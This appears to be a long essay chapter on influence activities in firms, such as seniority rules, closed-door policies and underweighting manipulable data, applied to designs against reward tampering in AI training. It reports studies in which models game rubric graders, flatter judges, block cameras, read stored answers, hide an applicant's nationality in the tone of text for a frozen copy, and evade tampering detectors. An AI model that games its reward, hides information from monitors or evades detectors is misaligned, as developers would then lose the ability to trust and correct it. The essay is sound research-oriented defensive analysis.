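Airlines have used seniority for the kind of decision in the example. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trans World Airlines, Inc. v. Independent Federation of Flight Attendants* (1989) describes a system that gave a vacant job assignment, flight schedule or base to the most senior qualified attendant who bid for it. This fits Milgrom's advice, because the airline could still insist on qualifications, which matter to passengers, while seniority settled the choice among qualified attendants. However, a union may also favour seniority simply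 because it protects long-serving members.

Milgrom and Roberts (1990) find a similar logic in the diamond trade. In 1980 the selling arm of De Beers supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the world market. It sorted rough stones into categories and offered each buyer a box at a fixed price. Buyers could inspect the stones for as long as they liked but could not negotiate the price or the contents, and De Beers stopped inviting buyers who refused a box. Which buyer got which stone made little difference to the total value of the trade. Haggling over each stone would have made both sides spend a great deal examining them, mostly to decide how to share the gains.

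### Why financial incentives come last

Milgrom and Roberts's *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* compares three ways to discourage lobbying. A firm can limit who has access to decision makers and who takes part in decisions. It can change its decision criteria to favour people who do productive work well. Or it can pay employees directly to divide their time as the firm wishes. In their model, an efficiently designed organisation always changes access and criteria before it resorts to financial incentives.

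The promotion contest between two programmers helps explain the ranking. The promotion was worth 20, and an hour spent on credentials was worth 1.6, compared with a bonus of 1 for an hour of output. The firm could raise the bonus above 1.6, but it would then pay more than 16, instead of 10, for ten hours of output. A larger bonus would also make the programmers' pay depend more on luck in measured output.

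Alternatively, the firm could give credentials less weight, so that an hour spent on them raised the chance of promotion by less than 5 percentage points. That hour would then be worth less than 1, and both programmers would go back to producing at the old bonus. The firm would sometimes promote the wrong person, but a small departure from the best criteria affects only close decisions, where choosing the slightly weaker candidate does little harm.

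Organisations tend to motivate people more through career advancement than through performance pay, a puzzle that *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* discusses. This fits the ranking but doesn't confirm it, because firms may also avoid performance pay to protect morale or employees' own interest in the work.

Pay can still help by reducing what employees have at stake. Milgrom and Roberts describe how Japanese firms involved employees extensively in decisions without encouraging much lobbying. Key decision makers had jobs for life, pay varied little among people of the same age, senior executives earned relatively little, and promotion depended largely on seniority. These policies gave employees less to gain from any particular decision, so firms could listen to them more safely.

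### Closing the door

Powell gives a model of what a firm gains and loses by limiting access. Two managers work on the same product. One wants its reputation to rest on durability and the other on novelty, and they have two decisions to make about it. A decision is a number d, and each manager's loss from it is

(α/2)(d − s − b)²

where s is the unknown state of the market, b is the manager's bias, and α is how much the manager cares. The difference between the two managers' biases is Δ.

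Both managers see a signal of s, and either can secretly shift it, for instance by rewording the questions in a consumer survey. A shift of λ costs λ²/2 in time taken from other work. Whoever controls a decision sets it at their own estimate of s plus their own bias. The other manager therefore expects it to be Δ away from the ideal, and would gain αΔ for each unit by which it moved closer, at least for small moves. One unit of influence moves the estimate, and so the decision, by the signal weight φ. If the manager lacks control of N decisions, a unit of influence is worth NαΔφ in total. The marginal cost of influence is λ, so the manager chooses

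λ = N·α·Δ·φ

The manager in charge expects this and subtracts it, just as Stein's investors do, so the influence wastes time without changing the decisions.

Let α = 1 for both managers, Δ = 2 and φ = 0.8. If one manager controls both decisions, the other exerts 2 × 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 3.2 units of influence and neglects work worth 3.2²/2 = 5.12. If each manager controls one decision, each exerts 1.6 units and neglects work worth 1.28, or 2.56 together. Total influence is the same, but the neglected work is worth half as much because each manager gives up only their least important tasks, while a single manager exerting all the influence would have to neglect more valuable ones as well.

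Dividing control can be a mistake if one manager cares more about the decisions than the other. If one manager's α were 1.2 and the other's were 1, divided control would be better only when φ was above about 0.36. Below that, the signal would be less informative, so there would be less influence to prevent, and it would be better to let the manager with more at stake decide both matters.

Separate ownership is one way to divide control. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that firms sometimes spin off unprofitable subsidiaries partly to stop the subsidiaries' employees from lobbying head office to cover the losses. Powell cites a study by Forbes and Lederman (2009), which argues that the main obstacle to US airlines owning regional carriers is that the carriers' lower-paid staff would lobby for higher pay.

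The managers can also adopt a closed-door policy. They agree in advance that the one in charge will receive no signal, perhaps by cutting the staff who gather information or by filling that manager's diary. With no signal to shift, the other manager exerts no influence, which saves 5.12 when one person controls both decisions. But that person must now decide from prior beliefs alone. If those beliefs have precision h, the missing information costs the two managers 2φ/h altogether. With α = 1 for both, the closed door beats an open one under unified control when

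2φ/h < 2Δ²φ², or φh > 1/Δ²

In the example, φh must exceed 0.25. If φ stays at 0.8 and h is 1, the loss from closing the door is 1.6, which is less than the loss from influence under either unified or divided control. If h is 0.5, the loss is 3.2, which is less than under unified control with an open door but more than under divided control. If h is 0.1, the loss is 16, much more than under either. Closing the door makes most sense when the managers disagree strongly but already know a lot about the market.

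A nearly closed door may be better than a fully closed one. In Powell's formulas, the managers can add noise to the signal, which reduces its weight from 0.8 to a smaller number w. In the example with unified control, the loss from influence is 8w² and the loss from missing information is 2(0.8 − w)/h. If h is 1, the total loss is lowest at w = 0.125, where it is about 1.48, compared with 1.6 for a fully closed door, where w is 0. The small weight is better because it preserves some information while attracting hardly any influence.

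Other remedies follow from the same equation. Weaker bonuses or smaller operations could lower α, and a narrower strategy on which the managers agree could lower Δ. Outside consultants could improve what the managers know beforehand, which would raise h and so lower φ. Hiding the evaluator's identity, as in the Chinese experiment, can reduce influence without depriving the evaluator of evidence.

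Powell assumes that influence neither worsens nor improves decisions. Refusing to hear lobbying is more valuable than the model implies if lobbying confuses the decision-maker, and less valuable if the prospect of lobbying leads people to gather information. For example, the division manager in Laux's model would have no reason to investigate projects if head office never listened.

Data on real firms don't settle whether closed doors work. Powell discusses a survey by Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), who scored manufacturing plants on 18 management practices, such as their promotion criteria. Firms with higher scores were more profitable and grew faster. Powell argues that rigid practices could still be right for the firms that use them. Strong disagreement among managers may both hurt a firm's performance and make a closed door necessary, in which case opening it would make matters worse. But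 Powell acknowledges that some managers may not know about better practices and would benefit from changing. The correlation between rigid practices and poor performance fits both explanations.

### Giving the data less weight

Powell's managers restrict information to save time, which makes their decisions worse. Frankel and Kartik show in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that an evaluator who cares only about accuracy can also gain from restraint. The evaluator should commit to giving the data less weight than will seem right once the data arrive, because this makes the data more accurate.

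Take the earlier programmers, whose quality η and gaming ability γ are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 10. The manager announces a weight w, and will estimate a programmer's quality as w times the score, with everything measured relative to the average programmer. A larger w makes gaming more worthwhile, so with the stakes set at 1 the score is

x = η + wγ

The error in the estimate is wx − η, which equals w²γ − (1 − w)η. Its average square is therefore

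100 × [(1 − w)² + w⁴]

The first term is the cost of underusing real differences in quality, and the second is the cost of rewarding gaming.

A naive manager might set w at 1, since scores would equal quality if nobody gamed them. Once the programmers respond, half of the variation in scores comes from gaming, and the best weight for those scores is 1/(1 + 1²) = 0.5. If the manager switches to 0.5, the programmers game less and the best weight rises to 0.8. Switching to 0.8 leads to more gaming and lowers the best weight to 0.61. If the manager keeps adjusting, w settles at about 0.68, which is the best weight for the scores that the programmers produce in response to it.

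The most accurate rule uses a different weight, about 0.59, which solves 2w³ + w = 1 and minimizes the average squared error. The table separates the error that would remain even with the best use of the scores from the extra error caused by the wrong weight.

| Announced weight | Error that the scores leave | Extra error from the wrong weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.59 | 25.8 | 3.1 | 28.9 |
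| 0.68 | 31.8 | 0 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the manager lowers the weight from 0.68 to 0.67, the scores become more informative, which reduces the error by about 0.6. The weight is now slightly wrong for the new scores, but such a small departure from the best weight adds less than 0.1 to the error. Further reductions add more and more error from the wrong weight, and below 0.59 they increase the total error.

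The reduction is modest in this example, about 9 per cent of the total error. In Frankel and Kartik's slides on the paper, if quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the best committed weight falls further below the settled weight as scores become easier to game, approaching about 79 per cent of it. For some other combinations of values, the settled weight is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the committed weight removes nearly all the error.

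The argument depends on programmers differing in their ability to game. If they all gamed equally well, the manager could correct every score exactly and would have no reason to commit to a lower weight. The argument also depends on what the manager wants to learn. If that were γ instead of η, the best committed weight would be higher than the settled one, at least when the two traits are not negatively related. A university that values the persistence behind good exam preparation might therefore be wrong to give its entrance exam less weight. The best weight also rises if some of the effort behind the score is useful work.

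### Harsher or softer standards

Many evaluators have to make a yes-or-no decision, so they need a pass mark instead of a weight. In *Testing under Information Manipulation*, Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun ask whether an evaluator should raise or lower the pass mark to discourage manipulation. In their model, a manager decides whether to hire a candidate who may or may not be fit for the job. The candidate knows whether they are fit and can make a hidden effort to raise the test result. The manager announces the pass mark before the candidate chooses how much effort to make.

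A hypothetical test shows why the answer can go either way. Scores have a standard deviation of 10 and, without manipulation, average 50 for unfit candidates and 70 for fit ones. If the pass mark is 50, the first point an unfit candidate gains by cheating raises the chance of passing by about 4 percentage points. The increase is 2.4 points if the mark is 40 or 60, and only 0.5 if it is 30 or 70. Cheating is most tempting when the candidate expects to score close to the pass mark, so a manager can discourage it by moving the mark away from 50 in either direction.

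Whether the manager should commit to a lower or a higher pass mark to discourage cheating depends on what the manager believes about candidates before the test. Suppose that hiring an unfit candidate and rejecting a fit one are equally bad. If 98 per cent of candidates are fit, a manager who ignored cheating would set the mark at about 40, and one who wants to discourage it should commit to a lower mark. If 88 per cent are unfit, the mark would be about 70 if the manager ignored cheating, and the manager should commit to a higher one. In both cases the adjustment favours the decision the manager would have made without a test.

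Fit candidates may also work to show that they are fit, which helps the manager tell them from the others. If encouraging this effort matters more than discouraging cheats, the pass mark should move towards 70, where fit candidates gain most from an extra point, so a mark of 40 should rise and a mark of 80 should fall. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun find the same reversal in their general model. They contrast their results with a model by Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda (2019), in which the best committed standard is always harsher. An evaluator who knows only that people manipulate a test therefore can't tell whether to make it harder or easier to pass.

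The US Food and Drug Administration gives drugs a "breakthrough" designation when early evidence suggests a large improvement on existing treatments. It later approved some of these drugs even though further trials had shown limited efficacy. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun regard this as consistent with a deliberately soft standard for promising candidates. But it is weak evidence for their theory, since regulators may have been lenient because patients had few alternatives.

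In their model, the manager can usually do even better by first asking candidates whether they are fit and testing only those who say yes. Unfit candidates will admit the truth if the manager gives them some chance of getting the job without a test, because this saves them the trouble of cheating. The manager must then sometimes hire someone who has just admitted to being unfit, and few managers could credibly promise to do that.

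### Getting round the rule

Under a rule, people know exactly what to aim for. If the owner promotes whichever programmer passes the most tests, nobody needs to flatter the manager, but both programmers have a strong reason to neglect security or store the test answers. Seniority is much harder to fake, but it gives little indication of who would do the job best, and it rewards only staying. Firms often have to choose between a measure that employees can manipulate and one that is less informative.

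One response is to leave employees unsure how the firm will reward them. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun cite work by Ederer and colleagues (2018) on "opaque" contracts, which can help a principal get an agent to balance effort between tasks. But such contracts lack the clarity of a rule, and employees may suspect that an evaluator who won't reveal the formula is just using discretion.

Even seniority rules can be exploited. *Flight Attendant ‘Cartel’ Busted*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports that some senior attendants at American Airlines used their priority to claim desirable trips, then passed them to junior colleagues for cash, about $200 on average, or other favours. This may waste little, since the money is only transferred and the trips go to people who want them, but it undermines the purpose of reserving the best trips for long-serving staff.

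The airline's response shows how discretion can return when a firm enforces a rule. American wanted to be the sole judge of which attendants were selling trips. The union agreed to help stop the practice only if it had a say in the standards. Someone still had to decide whether a swap was a favour between friends or a sale, and attendants under suspicion had good reason to try to influence that decision. Lobbying can also begin earlier, while a firm is still choosing its rule, because employees who expect to gain from a seniority rule will argue for one.

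### Keeping the promise

Once the programmers have responded to the announced weight of 0.59, there is less gaming, and the manager would get the most accurate estimates by switching to a weight of 0.74, which would reduce the total error from 28.9 to 25.8. But if the programmers expect the switch, they will game more from the start, and the weight will end up back at 0.68 with an error of 31.8. The promise to use 0.59 is therefore worth making only if the manager can keep it even though breaking it would improve the estimates.

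Milgrom and Roberts doubt that managers can keep such promises while they retain the right to intervene. A written rule does not restrict a manager who can make exceptions to it. The airline seniority system was stronger because it was part of a union agreement. When TWA and its attendants negotiated a new agreement, they bargained over wages and working conditions but left the seniority system alone.

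Closing the door works differently, because the manager can't use evidence that nobody has collected. Letting the manager see only a blurred version of the scores would make Frankel and Kartik's problem worse in the example, even though it also limits the evidence available. A manager who makes the best use of blurred scores has an error of 100 × (1 − w), where w is the resulting weight. More blurring lowers w, which raises the error above 31.8. Blurring helped Powell's managers because influence wasted their time, whereas here the evaluator cares only about accuracy.

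An intermediary may be able to help when there are several kinds of data. Frankel and Kartik discuss a model by Ball (2020) in which an intermediary combines several measures into one score and commits to the formula. The decision maker sees only that score and can use it freely. The intermediary can take manipulation into account when weighting the measures, and the decision maker can't undo the weighting without the original data. A developer who has a computer apply a fixed reward formula also limits case-by-case judgement, but can still rewrite the formula between training runs.

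Competition makes restraint harder. If many banks lend to the same people, a bank that underweights credit scores will make worse loans than its rivals, and borrowers will still game their scores for the other banks. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to settle at the equivalent of 0.68, and suggest that reaching 0.59 might take government intervention or collusion among lenders. A large search engine has more control because websites adjust to its ranking formula in particular. It can reduce gaming by changing its formula, provided it doesn't change the formula back when the cleaner data arrive.

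## Removing the incentive to tamper in AI training

A firm that limits its evaluators' discretion has to take its employees' motives largely as given, but AI developers choose the rule by which a system learns. They can therefore try to design training so that the system gains nothing even if it tampers successfully. Several designs do this by breaking the causal chain from an agent's action, through the reward process, to its reward.

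### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent that maximises future reward can gain by changing the function that will calculate it. Everitt and colleagues analyse an alternative called current-reward-function optimisation, in which the agent predicts what each plan would do to the world and scores the results with its current reward function. Rewriting the function would still change the rewards the agent receives later, but those rewards don't affect which plan it chooses.

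In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent's three plans earned observed rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step, and the plan that earned 3 involved reversing the setting for diamonds. The starting reward function wrongly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Under that function, the same plans are worth −1, 2 and 1, so the agent no longer gains by reversing the setting.

The agent may still have an incentive to protect its reward function from correction. If the person in the grid corrects the settings, the agent will later fetch the diamond and leave the rocks, which is worth −1 under its current reward function. An agent that foresees this avoids the person and collects the rocks. To prevent this, designers can make the agent plan as if it would keep pursuing its current goal whatever happens to the reward function. It then has no reason to seek or avoid correction. In the grid, the agent takes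 the direct route, which crosses the person's square, so the person corrects the settings and the agent collects the diamond.

If an agent scores its plans by its current reward function, changing that function no longer directly affects the reward it计算s for a plan. If the agent also ignores future changes to the function, its planning doesn't account for how those changes would affect its later actions. Both results assume that the function scores only states of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent might still gain by changing the function if, for example, other people could read it and cooperated only with agents whose goals they liked.

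A firm could get a similar effect by promising to pay each project's bonus under the formula in force when the project began. Nobody on the project would then gain by lobbying for a new formula. Milgrom and Roberts doubted that managers could keep such promises. An AI developer doesn't need to make one, because the agent disregards changes to the reward function even though the developer remains free to make them.

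Such an agent is difficult to build. Everitt and colleagues analyse it theoretically, without experiments, and their agent explicitly scores plans with a reward function. As Turner argued, ordinary reinforcement learning may only strengthen whatever behaviour earned reward, even if the reward came from a function the system had altered.

### Learning the goal from evidence

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and people's feedback as evidence about it. Feedback that the agent has faked gives it no information about that function, so it gains nothing by faking it. The agent is like Stein's investors, who correct for evidence they know is distorted. But designers must specify how feedback relates to the true goal, including when someone has tampered with the feedback. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction.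 It may also have such a strong incentive to gather information that it forces people to answer questions.

Another version uses the reward function that people would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the person in the grid and staying there. Manipulating the real person doesn't change what that person would have said under that policy. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the person would not have made under that policy.

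These designs protect the reward function but not its inputs. Designers can address input tampering by basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on the camera image. An agent that has stuck fake diamonds on its lens can still know that they are fake. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. Firms have no close equivalent, because they can't base pay on employees' private beliefs about their work.

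### Judging an action the agent may not have taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that needs no explicit planning. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other, taking its long-term consequences into account. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

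Suppose an agent either works, which deserves an approval score of 1, or tampers, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor sends. It currently does each half the time.

| Action taken | Action judged | Deserved score | Score received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 10 |

In ordinary training, the supervisor always judges the action the agent took, so only the top and bottom rows occur. Tampering earns 10 and work earns 1, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, all four rows are equally likely. The supervisor's scores then average 6 for work and 5 for tampering. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so work still leads by 1 point, as it would without tampering.

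The general proof is short. Let δ(k) be the deserved score of the judged action k, c the amount that tampering adds, and π(k) the probability of choosing k. The average training update is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c)∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k)∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

where ∇ means the direction of change in the system's parameters. The right-hand side can separate c from k because the agent draws the two actions independently. The last factor is zero because probabilities always add up to one. What remains is the update that honest scores would have produced.

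The proof assumes that tampering raises every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because some actions make a supervisor think better of that same action. If tampering in the example added 10 only to scores for tampering, its average score would be 10 times the probability that the agent tampers. Training would then discourage tampering until the agent did it more than 10 per cent of the time, after which training would favour it.

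Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The world stored each feedback score as the distance between two blocks, so agents could change a score by pushing or throwing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
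| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval did no worse. Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval, which the agents maximised one step at a time. Agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered when they came across the blocks but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. However, the approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, whereas human supervisors would have to judge actions without seeing where they led.

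Grading employees on a curve has a similar effect. If only the ranking counts, an employee gains nothing by putting the boss in a generous mood, because that raises everyone's marks. But a firm has to judge the work its employees actually did, while a training algorithm can adjust an agent using a judgement about something the agent never did.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

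Some tampering takes several steps, such as disabling a camera now in order to cheat later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed a training method to remove the incentive for such plans even when nobody can detect them. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to the reward that follows it over the whole task. MONA counts only the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

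r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and A is the overseer's approval. The overseer must base A on a prediction, without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose an AI first writes tests and then writes code that must pass them. Easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point for being correct. The code later earns 1 point on easy tests but only 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary training is based on the total, which is 2 with easy tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA excludes the later points when evaluating the tests, so the two kinds tie. If the overseer adds 0.2 for the usefulness of thorough tests, training favours those.

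MONA trains the agent on each action without counting any later rewards. The agent can still increase its reward by misleading the overseer about the present action, for example by flattering the overseer in a single answer or writing code that returns stored test answers, which takes only one step. MONA stops this training from rewarding multi-step plans, but a system may still follow plans it learned elsewhere.

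Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three settings, two of them with language models.

1. A model wrote tests and then code, as in the example. Ordinary training taught it to write simple tests. It earned a higher training reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.
2. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. The model from ordinary training learned to hide it in the tone of the text, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than an identical Welsh applicant's. The MONA model did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.
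3. An agent in a small grid could earn extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing two boxes into a hole instead of one. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera, and MONA did not.

The protection failed in one variant of the loan experiment, where a frozen copy of the model finished each task and the approval score depended on the result. The trained model learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy through its tone, and the cheating returned.

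MONA's drawback is that an agent can't learn a good strategy unless the overseer can see why it is good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when people could still mostly detect and correct reward hacking.

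Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined how much performance depends on the overseer. In the original data from the camera grid, an ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time. A MONA agent with ideal approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced the ideal approval with learned models that predicted intended and cheating behaviour. The best version also never cheated, but behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure may reflect short training more than poor approval.

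Holmström's managers have no career reason to work or to manipulate once no future wage depends on their results, as at retirement. MONA deliberately creates the same condition in AI training. Firms can replace the lost motive to work with a larger bonus, and MONA replaces it with approval. MONA's protection requires that this approval not depend on results, as a bonus normally does. A firm also can't decide how much its employees care about the future. MONA conflicts in one respect with Su's reputation scheme for AI assistants, because the scheme needs an agent that cares about later rewards and MONA removes that concern in training.

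### Automatic checks and fixed rubrics

In AI training, the closest equivalent to limiting an evaluator's discretion is replacing a human rater with a fixed check. An agent can't flatter a program that compares its answer with the correct one. Where no such program exists, developers often write a list of weighted criteria for each question, called a rubric, and use another language model to check which criteria an answer meets. The rubric reduces how much the grader has to judge, but some judgement remains.

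The judgement left to the grader can be a serious weakness. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader, and had three more capable models check the grading. At regular intervals, the researchers measured how many of the criteria that the grader newly counted as met were rejected by all three checkers. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

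Using a better grader did not fix the flaws in the rubric. After training with the strong medical grader, judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out.

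This is close to what Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model predicts when a strong reward covers only some of the tasks. The evidence is limited because the judges were all language models and Mahmoud and colleagues did not repeat their training runs to see how much the results vary by chance. Still, leaving the grader little to decide evidently doesn't stop an agent from aiming at the grading rule.

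Fully automatic checks have the same problem when they accept too much. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports experiments in which a small model trained on deliberately weakened checks while an exact check scored every output. In every replication run, one over-lenient check lowered the true reward compared with training on the exact check, and another lowered it further. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language model whose reward from an imperfect check rose while its correctness fell. A correction based on audits reversed this.

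*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimiser that rewrote a model's instructions to raise the model's scores from a language-model judge. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the optimiser instructed the model to wrap every explanation in stock text full of them. This is a reason to prefer mechanical checks. But in early runs of the same project, agents had access to folders containing stored answers, and read them. Mechanically comparing outputs with the right answers does not protect against that.

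### Several graders, or unpredictable ones

The Chinese experiment reduced influence activities by hiding which supervisor would evaluate a recruit. Developers can similarly use several graders, so that an agent gains less by exploiting one grader's weakness.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics by asking a grader, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the grader gave to "yes". Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and call it "the only logical conclusion". Averaging the scores from four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the same phrases raised most of those scores. Masking has the same weakness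 when both supervisors in an office like deference.

Giving the grader the correct answer on just 1 per cent of questions largely prevented the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the grader's standard of correctness. The logarithm may also help, because it makes the penalty for failing a rare check very large, like a heavy fine after a random audit. Suppose the grader gives an honest answer a probability of 0.95 and a persuasive wrong one 0.99. Their rewards are −0.05 and −0.01, so the wrong answer does slightly better. If a grader given the correct answer assigns the wrong one a probability of 0.0001, its reward is −9.2. With such checks on 1 per cent of questions, the wrong answer's average reward falls to about −0.10, which is worse than the honest answer's.

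Graders can also share mistakes that nobody has exploited. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions it had never trained on, the model trained with that judge refused to name 98 per cent of the former-state capitals it had previously known. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two models trained with it refused 85 and 95 per cent. When one judge wrongly rejected an answer, at least two of three others usually did too.

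Yue and Vance got better results from a simpler rule, which rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples from before training agreed on, and for abstaining when those samples disagreed. The model earned almost the same true reward as one trained with the correct answers. The rule works rather like promotion by seniority, because nothing the model writes during training can change the earlier samples. It suits short factual answers, but many tasks have no single answer for the samples to agree on.

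Developers can also vary what one grader rewards instead of adding graders. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of each rubric at every training step and tracked quality with a stronger judge that played no part in training. With the full rubric, the stronger judge's scores for their largest model on science questions peaked and then fell by 21.5 points. The decline was 18.0 points when they removed about 30 per cent of the criteria and 16.4 points when they removed about half.

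Random dropping should have a limited effect, because it doesn't favour honest ways of meeting a criterion over easy tricks. If a criterion counts only half the time, both earn half as much reward on average. Yang and colleagues show that dropping leaves the average direction of training unchanged and mainly adds noise to the reward for answers that depend on a single criterion. In theory, masking in the Chinese experiment did more, because it halved the reward for pleasing a particular supervisor and left the reward for ordinary work intact.

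Duplicate criteria weaken the effect further. If three criteria cover nearly the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of being removed, all three are removed only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the stronger judge's scores further.

### Weaker optimisation

Firms often use weak bonuses so that employees don't neglect what the bonus leaves out. Developers can similarly limit how far the reward can change the system in training, for example with a larger KL penalty or by stopping early. They don't need to know which trick the system might find to set these limits, but the limits also hold back useful learning.

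In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without such limits exploited its grader in 49.8 per cent of cases under one set of instructions. A larger penalty on change reduced the cheating, but mostly by preventing the model from learning, and its accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. A model under a heavy penalty only keeps the abilities it started with, unlike the home-repair contractor on a fixed payment, who still did useful work.

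Stopping early requires knowing when to stop, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that true quality may start to fall before the training reward levels off. This happened to Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model with the weak grader. Its score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, but the training reward showed no sign of the decline.

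Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that developers can measure without an outside judge. They compared how likely the model was to write certain answers when it could see the rubric and when it could not. This gap shrank while the model was really improving. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the independent judges' scores peaked. A developer could stop training when the gap is smallest, but Rentschler and Roberts note that early stopping in general leaves the flaw in the grader.

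### What the designer has to foresee

The designs differ in whether they remove the motive to manipulate or only make manipulation harder, and in how much developers must know beforehand.

| Design | Effect on the motive | What developers must know or ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Judging plans by the current reward function | Removes the motive to change the function | Which part of the system is the reward function |
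| Decoupled approval | Removes the motive if tampering raises all scores equally | That no action raises its own score in particular |
| MONA | Removes the motive to prepare later cheating, but not to mislead the present overseer | How large a step the overseer can judge |
| Checks and rubrics | Remove the motive to flatter a person, but add one to game the check | The faults that the check should penalise |
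| Several or changing graders | Make manipulation harder | Whether the graders share weaknesses |
| Weaker optimisation | Weakens the motive for useful and harmful changes alike | When, or how strongly, to hold training back |
| Repairs and detectors | Make known tricks harder | What the tricks look like |

Repairs depend the most on foresight. *RubricArmor* (2026) presents a way to fix defects in a rubric before training begins. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports that rubrics improved by comparing many strong, varied answers delayed the decline in quality during long training, but doesn't claim that they prevented it. Developers can also plant weak points to test whether they notice when models exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving a judge known biases and watching when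 models began to exploit them. Such tests are less informative about kinds of exploit nobody has thought of.

Detectors can become less reliable when developers train agents against them. In the apple-collecting experiment, Uesato and colleagues built a detector that caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. When they added a penalty for detected tampering, a new agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. They point out that developers could instead use a detector only to decide whether to release a system. Training would then not directly reward the system for evading the detector, although retraining repeatedly until a system passed would still favour evasion to some extent.
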